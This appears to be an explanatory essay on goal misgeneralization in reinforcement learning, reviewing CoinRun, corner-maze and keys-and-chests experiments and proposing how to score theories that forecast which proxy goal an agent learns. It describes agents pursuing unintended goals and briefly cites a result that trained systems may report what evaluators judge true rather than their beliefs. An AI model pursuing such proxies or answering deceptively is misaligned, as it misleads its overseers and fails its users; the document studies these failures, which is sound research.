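# Can theories of generalization predict the wrong goals that reinforcement-learning agents learn?

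## What goal misgeneralization is and how a case can test a theory

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. In another of their games, an agent rewarded only for opening chests went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

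Both agents had received correct rewards throughout. This separates goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, in which an agent learns the wrong behavior because designers rewarded it. It also makes the outcome hard to predict. The rewards in CoinRun did not distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, so something else determined which goal the agent learned. Researchers have proposed several factors, including neural networks' tendency toward simple functions and the ease with which they pick up certain visual features. Such accounts can often explain a wrong goal after it has been observed, but predicting it before training is harder.

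### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes its environment at each step, picks an action, and receives numbers called rewards. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one attempt at a game level. Training searches for a policy with a high return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. In the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, the only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.999, so a coin 200 steps away adds about 8.2 to the return.

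The policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. Agents that take screen images as input usually have a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. In the CoinRun agent, one convolutional network feeds both an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current position.

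*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the method used to train these agents. In each round, the current policy plays for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm computes an advantage, A, for each action, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic had estimated. The algorithm then changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. Large changes can wreck a policy, so PPO takes the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the smaller of rA and the same product with r clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, as in the CoinRun runs, making an action with a positive advantage more than 20 per cent more probable in one round does not increase this quantity any further.

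This procedure updates the agent using pixels, actions and rewards, without any reference to a coin. The agent can therefore learn to use any pattern in the pixels that leads to rewarded actions.

An agent could also earn its rewards by memorizing the levels. To prevent this, researchers use procedural generation, in which a program turns a number into a complete level with its own layout and obstacles. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun this way in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts on the far left and dies if it touches an obstacle. An episode ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained at 16,000. CoinRun then became the first of 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse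 and colleagues released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In every game, the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from 15 actions. Agents in these games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between familiar and new levels, and Langosco and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000.

### The definition

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for a policy in an environment that differs from its training. It requires low reward in the new environment, together with behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of an arbitrary rule. To make the second requirement exact they compare two probabilities for the path τ that the policy takes:

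- p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions according to a prior weight for each;
- p_dev(τ), the probability of the path if it came from a "device", meaning any fixed rule from observations to actions, averaged over many such rules in the same way.

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the agent mixture (p_agt) and 30 under the device mixture (p_dev), so pursuing a goal explained these paths far better. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device mixture. The team generated all these paths from hand-written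 rules, so the check tests the formula but provides little evidence about trained networks. They also acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For the Procgen games, they instead watched the agents and proposed a goal that fitted their behaviour.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a broader definition that covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new environment, which they provisionally define as needing only a little further tuning to do the task well. When they flip one agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their definition uses "goal" to describe behaviour, so the network does not have to contain any internal representation of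 one.

The intended goal is what the training reward is given for, such as reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns about the same reward in training, such as reaching the end of the level.

### Why the conditions do not pick the winner

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralization can occur. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it memorizes sequences of moves and fails elsewhere. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They call these conditions "by no means sufficient". Both hold for the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, but they would also hold for an agent trained on the same levels that had learned to go to the coin.

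In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that this is possible. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount. Suppose that a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and that returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at either this policy or one that pursues the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they show only that misgeneralization is possible and do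 not model which policy training favours. In CoinRun with the coin always at the end, α is zero, so even perfect optimization can produce either policy.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of the same form for systems that answer questions. If a training strategy does not favor one equally capable agent over another, it may produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true rather than one that honestly reports its beliefs. This holds even if every evaluation during training is correct.

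This situation is called underspecification, which means that several different policies fit the training environment equally well. Shah and colleagues give a small example in which an assistant learns to book flights by watching two of Alice's choices. It models her preferences as three weights, for cost (c), number of stops (s) and flying at night (n). Her two choices reduce to three inequalities: 3c ≥ s, n ≥ c + s, and c + n ≥ s. Her true weights, −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night, satisfy all three. So do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who prefers expensive flights and flying at night. A whole region of other weights also satisfies them, so the assistant cannot identify Alice's true weights from these two choices alone.

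D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem is common in practice. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random parts of training. The models scored about equally on ordinary held-out data but diverged on stress tests, inputs designed to expose what a model relies on. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A prediction of what a network will learn may therefore have to give the proportion of seeds that produce each outcome.

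Apart from chance, the choice among policies that fit equally well depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever in the network and the training algorithm favours one policy over another. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler or more favoured features or because they offer reward more often. Both reasons are plausible, but they come with no way to measure how simple or favoured a feature is in a given game. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework "does not predict in advance" which goal training will produce.

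### Forecast, run, score

A documented case can still test a theory that is supposed to do better. The tester first lists the goals that fit the training levels. The theory then has to produce a ranking of those goals, or preferably a probability for each, from facts available before the run: the network's architecture, the reward, the program that generates the levels, the training algorithm and the length of training. Next, the tester trains the agent and tests it in levels where the listed goals call for different behaviour. Finally, the tester compares the forecast with the goal the agent pursued.

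An invented forecast for CoinRun can serve as an example. In training, the coin always lies against the wall at the right end of the level, so four goals fit the agent's training: reach the coin, reach the end wall, keep moving right, or reach a spot where a coin and a wall stand together. Two invented levels can tell these goals apart. In level A, the coin lies on open ground halfway along, and the character can walk through the end wall onto more floor. In level B, the character starts in the middle. The coin lies against a wall some way to the left, and nearer on the right is a bare wall that the character can also walk through.

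| Goal | Behaviour in level A | Behaviour in level B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Goes to the coin | Goes left to the coin |
| End wall | Goes to the end wall and stays | Goes right to the bare wall and stays |
| Rightward motion | Continues through the end wall | Continues through the bare wall |
| Coin and wall together | No settled destination | Goes left to the coin |

Level A alone would be a poor test of the combined goal, because an agent with no settled destination looks much like one that has lost its skills. An agent running to the right will also sometimes hit a coin in its path by accident, so the tester needs to know how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate from a policy that acts as if the coin were invisible.

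A theory's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the goal the agent learned, and lower is better. Suppose the agent learns to move right. A theory that gave 0.25 to each of the four goals scores −ln 0.25 = 1.39, the same as a guess based only on the list of goals. A theory that gave 0.7 to moving right and 0.1 to each of the others scores 0.36. If the agent had learned to go for the coin, that same theory would have scored 2.30, much worse than the equal guess. Misplaced confidence therefore raises the score sharply, and a theory that gave zero probability to the learned goal would have an infinite score.

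If different seeds lead to different goals, the score can be extended to the KL divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution lies from an observed one. Brown and Young (2026) judge their forecasts of agents' preferences this way in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. If eight of ten seeds produce rightward motion and two produce coin-seeking, the confident theory scores 0.25 and the uniform one 0.89. When all ten seeds agree, the divergence reduces to the simple logarithm above. All ten seeds test the same game, though, so a theory may do well because of something peculiar to CoinRun.

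A forecast earns this credit only if it is made before the result is known. Someone who has already watched the agent run through the wall can assign a probability of 0.7 to rightward motion, or 1.0 for a perfect score of zero, without predicting anything. An explanation that first appears after the result is a postdiction. Langosco and colleagues write that moving right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn" than going to the coin, but they had already seen which of the two the agent learned, and they offer no separate measure of ease. Their remark may well be true, but it can't be scored as a prediction.

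Sometimes a theory predates an experiment but is applied to it only afterward. For instance, a measure of simplicity published in 2018 yields no prediction about CoinRun until someone decides how to describe "reach the coin" and "move right" in its terms, and a person who already knows the result can choose descriptions that fit it. Such an application is stronger evidence for the theory than an explanation invented after the result, but weaker evidence than a forecast. The less freedom the theory leaves in how it is applied, the stronger the evidence. Models with fitted parameters raise the same concern, which researchers can address by fitting the parameters on one set of runs and scoring the model on another.

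### Chosen cases and chosen candidates

Published cases are a biased sample. Shah and colleagues write that they deliberately designed many of their examples to display the failure, and that the examples are therefore weak evidence of how likely it is. Of the five they present in detail, only two arose without such design, and they label one of those two as merely possible. Langosco and colleagues also built their environments to demonstrate the phenomenon. If every case is a failure, a crude rule that always gives 0.9 to "some proxy wins" would have an average log loss of 0.11 and seem very accurate. On an even mix of failures and successes, its average would be 1.20, worse than the 0.69 from assigning 0.5 every time.

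A fair test therefore also needs runs in which the agent learned the intended goal, preferably in nearly the same environment. Examples include runs with CoinRun agents that saw the coin in varied positions during training. Another set comes from Shah and colleagues' grid game, in which agents gain a point for each apple and lose one whenever a monster catches them. Agents can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but have no other value. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes can do well whether they always prefer shields or prefer them only while monsters remain. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200. Since the length of the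 training episodes is known before the run and separates the failure from the success, a useful theory ought to predict roughly where between 25 and 100 steps the change falls. Shah and colleagues also suggest getting an unselected sample by varying, one at a time, features that never varied in training and counting how often a wrong goal appears.

The test is also limited because the experimenter chooses the candidate goals, and the list may not include a correct one. In the shield game, the 25-step agents ended up between the two goals, collecting fewer shields than a pure shield-seeker would, so a forecaster choosing between only those two would have had no correct answer. And behaviour rarely singles out one candidate. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that heading for a tall, left-facing wall would also explain what their CoinRun agent did in its basic test, and they needed further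 experiments to favour moving right as the explanation.

The score also depends on how many candidate goals are on the list. A forecast that gives four candidates equal probability scores 1.39. If the experimenter merges two of them, the equivalent forecast over three candidates scores 1.10, even though nobody has learned anything more about the agent. Scores are therefore comparable only between theories tested on the same list. A forecaster can reserve some probability for "none of these", which keeps the score finite when the agent does something nobody thought of, but that probability doesn't predict any particular goal.

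## What the CoinRun and corner-maze agents learned

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. They tested the agents, without further training, in levels where the coin lay at a random spot that the character could reach. Agents trained from several seeds all generally ran past the coin while still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

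Two other teams saw the same behaviour in agents they had trained themselves. Shah and colleagues' agent dodged monsters to the end of the level, and then the episode timed out with no reward. They published randomly selected videos alongside the hand-picked ones, so viewers can check that the failure was not rare. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) copied the 2022 set-up, with the same number of levels and steps. One of their images shows the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

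That image is better evidence than most footage of the agent running right. CoinRun's screen shows only the part of the level around the character, and the network has no memory, so it chooses each action from a single frame. For much of a training episode, no coin is in view, and an agent pursuing the coin has to head right just like one pursuing the end of the level. An agent at the wall with the coin far behind it, off the screen, may have failed to reach the coin earlier and can't remember it. In the image from Armstrong and colleagues, the coin is on the screen, and the agent still doesn't turn round.

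### Moving right or reaching the wall

The coin wasn't the agent's goal, so Langosco and colleagues tried to identify the actual goal by examining the critic, which estimates future reward, separately from the actor.

In the training levels, an accurate critic should give its highest estimates near the end. The reward is close, so discounting barely reduces it, and few obstacles remain that could kill the character. High estimates there therefore don't indicate a mistake. The team needed to know whether the estimates depended on the coin or on its usual location.

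The critic evaluated 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. If the critic had learned to respond to the coin, its estimate should have risen when a coin appeared halfway through a level and dropped when the coin was missing from the end of a level.

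The team also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they are rough evidence. They sometimes showed buzzsaws, which are obstacles, as raising the estimate, so Langosco and colleagues considered only the size of each effect, not its direction. They acknowledge that the maps alone don't rule out some influence of the coin on the critic.

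Testing the actor required a different setup, because when the end wall is solid, an agent that moves right and an agent that heads for the wall end up in the same place. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through it. Instead, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor still kept moving right. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall.

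There were no exceptions in 114 attempts, so the true rate of exceptions in this test is probably below about 2.6 per cent. That figure describes how reliably this agent behaves once trained. To estimate how often training produces such an agent, the team would have to repeat the wall test on agents trained with many different seeds.

The actor and critic can learn different proxies because PPO uses the critic's estimates only to train the actor, which then plays without them. The two proxies never conflicted in the training levels, because moving right brought the character closer to the wall and the episode ended at the coin before the character could go any further. The actor therefore never had a chance to learn to stop at the wall.

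Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases. That may be right, but the two also had different tasks. The critic had to estimate how close the reward was, which the end wall indicates well. The actor only had to choose a movement, and moving right was a good choice in most frames, whether or not a wall was in view. Two networks with identical biases could therefore have learned different proxies. Separating the explanations would require varying the tasks while keeping the network the same, or the reverse.

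Either way, a theory has to predict the actor and the critic separately. The agent's behaviour at test time depends on the actor, so a theory that predicted "the end wall" would have been right about the critic but wrong about what the agent did.

The permeable wall works much like level A in the invented forecast for CoinRun, and it doesn't fully rule out one of the four candidate goals, finding a coin and a wall together. An agent with that goal would also pass through a bare wall, and it might keep moving right because it had always found the two there. Level B, with a coin against a wall to the left, would distinguish this goal from moving right, but none of the three teams describes a test of that kind. Their characters also always started on the far left, so moving right always meant moving away from the start. This second ambiguity is less serious because an agent without memory has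 no record of where it began.

### The coins the agent did collect

Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, which makes the failure look less dramatic in the statistics than in the videos. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues' baseline, a policy that cannot see the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues measured a similar gap. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A baseline policy that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in which levels came up, because the standard error with this many levels is only about 0.3 points.

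They suggest that the trained agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it would travel further than the baseline and run into more coins without pursuing them. This is a plausible explanation of their result, since their baseline has none of those skills.

It explains the gap in the 2022 experiment less convincingly. If Langosco and colleagues' baseline follows the trained agent's own movements and only hides the coin, it avoids lava just as well as the agent does. The gap would then need another cause, such as a weak attraction to visible coins or the way the team counted. They recorded goal misgeneralization only when an agent missed the coin and reached the end, so an agent that died on the way did not count. If the baseline included every missed coin, deaths alone could produce a gap. A member of the 2022 team confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues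 that the two teams had used different baselines, so percentages from one experiment can't settle the question for the other.

A cleaner comparison would run one trained agent through the same levels twice, once with the coin drawn on the screen and once without it, and count deaths the same way both times. Any difference in how often the agent touched the coin's position would then measure how strongly the coin attracts the agent.

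Armstrong and colleagues also give a sense of how large such an attraction could be. They used their company's proprietary method to infer two possible reward functions, had a human choose the one that corresponded to getting the coin, and trained an agent further with it. This agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of the levels. Outsiders can't easily check a proprietary method, and 71.70 per cent is not an upper limit. Still, the result suggests that agents with very different goals may have collection rates only 12 or 13 percentage points apart. The standard agent's rate is about a fifth of the way from the baseline's to the coin-seeking agent's, and better survival may account for all of its gain over the baseline.

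### Whether the network registers the coin

An agent could go past the coin because its network detects the coin but doesn't use it, or because its network doesn't detect the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that the network doesn't detect it. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent through 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent was unusually uncertain about what to do, for instance because no action had a high probability, the expert chose its next action.

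The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in an unusual place, though such a coin might have made it uncertain if it had learned to recognize coins.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a controller chose whether the agent or the expert should act. One controller took the screen as input, while the other took only the agent's internal features, which the next-to-last layer of the agent's network computes from the screen.

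| Controller's input | Calls the expert when the coin is present | Calls the expert when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first controller had clearly learned to call the expert when a coin appeared. The second could have learned this too if the agent's features had contained the necessary information, but it tended to call the expert near ledges instead. This worked well without any information about the coin itself, because many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges. The second controller had in effect learned a proxy of its own. Its score would not have shown this, since both controllers outperformed the expert playing alone.

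Trinh and colleagues say their analysis suggests that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. But the evidence is indirect. The controller's failure to use information about the coin doesn't prove that the information was missing, especially when ledges offered an easy alternative. An earlier layer of the network might also detect the coin even if the next-to-last layer has discarded that information. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to detect the coin from each layer's activity.

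Some evidence points the other way. Before the final version of the 2022 paper, members of that team examined a CoinRun network that other researchers had published. On ordinary levels, one of its features appeared to detect coins. On levels where the coin had been moved, several features responded to images that contained coins along with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins regardless of context. The team considered the results inconclusive.

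Jacob Hilton, who led the original analysis of that network, objected that the team had mixed two versions of CoinRun. The network had learned from the original game, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares in the top left corner of the screen, so the team had changed more than the coin's position. Hilton also noted that they had used the altered levels both to select the important features and to measure how much each contributed to the critic's estimate. A coin feature could have dropped out of the selection and still had some effect on the estimate. If its effect had weakened, that could be because the feature responded less to the moved coin or because the critic gave its response less weight.

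Hilton's objection concerns this search for features. He accepted that the agent's behaviour was best described as heading for the end of the level, and the permeable-wall test doesn't depend on the features. It is still unsettled whether the network detects the coin, and the answer could differ between trained networks. This uncertainty matters most for theories that explain wrong goals by what a network detects in its input.

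### The corner maze

In CoinRun, an agent has to move right whenever the coin is off the screen, which may make moving right an especially easy habit to learn. That explanation doesn't apply to the corner maze. In the original Procgen game Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

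The agent can't have done this just by moving up and right. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins separate passages without making a loop, so there is only one route between any two points. An agent that only moved towards the corner would soon get stuck in a dead end. To reach the corner reliably, it must sometimes move away from it. Langosco and colleagues therefore classify this proxy as a location, whereas the CoinRun actor's proxy is a direction.

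Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, came up with the idea for the experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues date his proposal to 2019, but Langosco and colleagues date it to 2020. Hubinger described an agent that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit and then enters a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. He believed that existing systems could already display what was later called goal misgeneralization. He also expected agents to favour proxies that were easier to pursue and simpler to specify in terms of their input.

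In Hubinger's example, the intended goal was to reach the end of the maze, and an agent that followed the arrow instead would have failed. Langosco and colleagues reversed these roles by rewarding the agent for reaching the object, which made the location the proxy. Their agent went to the location instead of the object, which would have counted as a success in Hubinger's version.

Hubinger therefore correctly predicted that the failure could occur, but he didn't predict which goal the agent would learn in the corner maze. We can't check his expectation about simpler proxies either, because he gave no way to measure whether a corner is simpler than a piece of cheese. Someone who took his example as a forecast, and expected the agent to pursue visible markers rather than locations, would have been wrong.

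Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the corner maze in 2025 with new code. They kept the network design largely the same and trained it with PPO, but they changed much of the game:

- The cheese was in the top left corner instead of the top right.
- All the mazes were the same size, and the program built them by placing blocks at random.
- The network received a grid of yes-or-no values, in several layers, instead of a colour image.

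The maze agents, trained with the cheese always in the corner, also learned to go to the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, they did poorly at finding it but well at reaching the corner, so they could still navigate. Agents learned the corner goal even when a small share of the training levels had the cheese in other places.

The change in input is the most informative of these differences. Cheese takes up only a few pixels of an image, so a network might learn to ignore it because it is hard to pick out from the background. In the new version, the grid covered the whole maze and had no colours or textures to confuse with the cheese. The agents still preferred the corner, so the 2022 result probably didn't depend on the cheese being hard to see. Both teams used nearly the same network design, so the replication doesn't test whether a very different network would learn the same goal.

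Neither team narrowed down the corner goal as thoroughly as Langosco and colleagues narrowed down the goal in CoinRun. An agent that goes to the top right corner might be heading for the corner itself, for the two outer walls that meet there, or for a fixed spot on the screen. The replication used mazes of a single size, so going to the corner always meant going to the same spot in the grid. Testing the trained agents in mazes of other sizes, or with the maze shifted across the grid, would help distinguish these goals. Brown and Young's 2026 maze experiments don't answer this question because they concern the colours and shapes of objects.

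### The results that a theory has to reproduce

A theory can be tested on whether it reproduces several results from the two games using facts available before training. For each case, the table lists the goals that training did not distinguish and what happened in a test where those goals required different behavior.

| Case | Goals tied in training | Result of the test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
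| CoinRun actor, coin moved | Coin; end of level | Generally ignores the coin and goes to the end | Separate training runs by Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues |
| CoinRun actor, permeable wall | End wall; rightward motion | Continues right through the wall | 114 of 114 times, one team |
| CoinRun critic | Coin; end wall | Highest estimate just before the wall; no significant effect of the coin | 950 images and the permeable-wall episodes, one team |
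| Corner maze | Cheese; corner | Goes to the corner | Two versions of the game, by Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues |

A theory should also allow for a weak attraction to the coin, which the baselines don't rule out. But it shouldn't predict a strong one, because the agent in Armstrong and colleagues' test collected the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a policy that ignores the screen.

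In both the first and last rows, the agent could have learned to pursue an object or to go in a certain direction or to a certain place, and in neither did it pursue the object. The rule that agents learn a direction or place rather than an object fits both results, but anyone could have invented it after seeing the CoinRun result. The two cases also share a training algorithm and nearly the same network, so they provide little more evidence for the rule than one case would.

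The disagreement between the actor and the critic is a harder test for a theory of generalization. The rule "position beats objects" doesn't explain why the actor runs through a wall where the critic expects the most reward. To predict that, a theory would need to consider what each part of the network was trained to do, as well as what appeared on the screen.

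## Keys and chests: goals that are steps toward the reward

The CoinRun and corner-maze agents learned to go in the direction or to the place where the reward was in training. Agents can also learn to pursue something they need to get the reward. In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game meant to produce this failure, and he named the wrong goal before anyone had trained an agent to play it.

In Barnett's game, an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by stepping on it. If it steps on a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, which uses up the key. Any key fits any chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Barnett wanted to train the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys, then test it in mazes with few chests and many keys. He expected it to learn to collect as many keys as possible and to keep collecting them even when it had no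 use for them.

His reason was that an agent surrounded by chests would nearly always run into one on its way to the next key. He also suggested keeping training episodes short, so that the agent would almost never run out of keys to find. Under these conditions, seeking keys would earn about as much reward as planning a route to the chests. Barnett compared this to human appetite, which evolved when calories were scarce and still makes people crave them now that food is plentiful.

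Barnett called this outcome a hope and gave no probability, so the logarithmic score can't be applied to it. But he named a particular wrong goal, using only facts available before training.

He also described a clear failure, in which the agent would find its way through a maze larger than any in training and collect many keys, but open few or no chests. Someone who responded to the proposal guessed that the failure would be milder, and that the agent would still open chests it saw while collecting keys. They also thought failure would be more likely if the agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. If it could see the whole maze, it could more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would also work in the test.

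To judge the result, Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hard-coded agents that work as efficiently as possible, one at collecting keys and the other at opening chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, it had probably learned the wrong goal. The comparison would have to focus on moments when the two hard-coded agents act differently. Both go for a key when they have none, and they differ most clearly once they have enough keys for all the remaining chests.

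### What the trained agent did

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment in an adapted version of Heist, a Procgen game. They reported it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. In the original game, according to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, a guide to the Procgen games, the player has to steal a gem from behind coloured locks whose keys are scattered around a maze. The adapted game had twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test.

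In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these, leaving chests unopened.

Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". They base this on watching the agent play, and don't report how many surplus keys it collected, how often it tried to reach the inventory, or how it compared with hard-coded agents. This is weaker evidence than the permeable-wall test provided for CoinRun.

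The only measurement for this game is the agent's average return, which was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels. That gap is hard to interpret, because if the test levels had fewer chests that could be opened, even a perfect agent would have earned less in them. The graph of returns would be more useful if it also showed the best possible return for each kind of level.

The description also fits the goal of collecting every key first and then opening every chest. An agent with this goal would make the same detours without valuing keys for their own sake. After picking up the last key, it would head straight for the remaining chests, while an agent that wanted only keys would have no reason to seek them out.

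Barnett was therefore right that the agent would collect keys it didn't need. His stronger expectation, that it would open few or no chests, has less support, and the milder guess seems closer to what happened. The standard version of Heist shows the whole maze on the screen. If the adapted version did too, the agent failed even though it could see the whole maze, which was supposed to make this failure less likely.

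### Does the agent learn what pays most often?

Koch and colleagues list several factors that could make an agent more likely to learn a proxy, drawing on a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One is a sparse true reward, which the agent rarely receives, combined with a dense proxy, which it achieves often. An agent that has to find a key, carry it through a maze and reach a chest gets little feedback while it is still moving almost at random, but finding a key is an easier first step.

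To support this idea, the 2022 version of the paper cites *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. They asked which reward function a designer, or evolution, should give an agent to make it successful. They called the measure of success fitness, and in their first experiment it was the number of meals an agent ate in its lifetime.

The agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, the food stayed for one step and then escaped, so the agent had to eat at once. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing again at each step. Singh and colleagues trained agents with each of 54,000 reward functions and looked for the one that led to the most meals.

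The best function rewarded more than just eating. In the version where food was available throughout, it gave between 0.3 and 0.7 for eating, and 0.1 or 0.2 to a hungry agent that had just opened a box. It gave small negative rewards in all other hungry states. Agents with this function ate more than agents with the best function based only on eating, so rewarding a step toward food helped a learner with limited time get more food.

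In the same experiment, some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents didn't take the time to eat. They resemble an agent that collects keys instead of opening chests.

However, Singh and colleagues chose the reward functions in an outer search, and each agent then received the chosen rewards throughout its life. The keys-and-chests agent never received a reward for collecting a key. The result from Singh and colleagues shows why rewarding an intermediate step can be useful, but it doesn't show that an agent will come to value that step without being rewarded for it.

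PPO has a mechanism that could produce something similar. An action's advantage depends on later changes in the critic's estimate and on rewards that the critic had not predicted. With the settings Koch and colleagues used, each step of delay multiplies these contributions by 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.949. Suppose that early in training, when the critic does not yet predict any reward, the agent picks up a key and opens a chest 40 steps later. The move onto the key then gets only about 12 per cent of the credit for the reward. Once the critic has learned that an agent with a key will probably open a chest soon, its estimate rises when the agent picks up a key, and the move onto the key gets full credit for that rise.

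Singh and colleagues call such learned predictions secondary reward, as opposed to the primary reward that defines the task. They note that in animals, a secondary reward loses its effect unless the animal often experiences it together with the primary reward it predicts. In the training mazes, nearly every key could lead to a chest, so training would have done little to lower the value the critic assigned to keys.

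This makes it plausible that the agent would learn to collect keys early, but it is less clear that collecting keys is the denser goal. Opening a chest uses up a key, so the agent can never open more chests than the number of keys it has picked up. Once it is competent, though, it opens about one chest per key in the training mazes, so it gets keys and rewards about equally often. Keys come much more often than rewards only at the beginning of training, when the agent finds keys but often fails to reach a chest with them.

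Frequency alone could also point to the wrong proxy. With twice as many chests as keys, an agent that wanders at random will probably step on chests more often than on keys, so "touch as many chests as possible" would be the denser goal. The account can exclude this goal if it also includes how reliably an event leads to reward, since touching a chest without a key achieves nothing. To forecast the goal, someone would have to decide before the run how to combine the two, and Koch and colleagues don't propose a formula.

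### What a surplus key costs

Barnett's own reason depends on how little an agent loses by seeking keys, not on how often it finds them. Keys are the limiting factor in the training mazes, so the agent needs every one of them to earn the highest possible reward. Picking up a key early may slightly delay the next chest, but the agent would need to collect that key eventually anyway.

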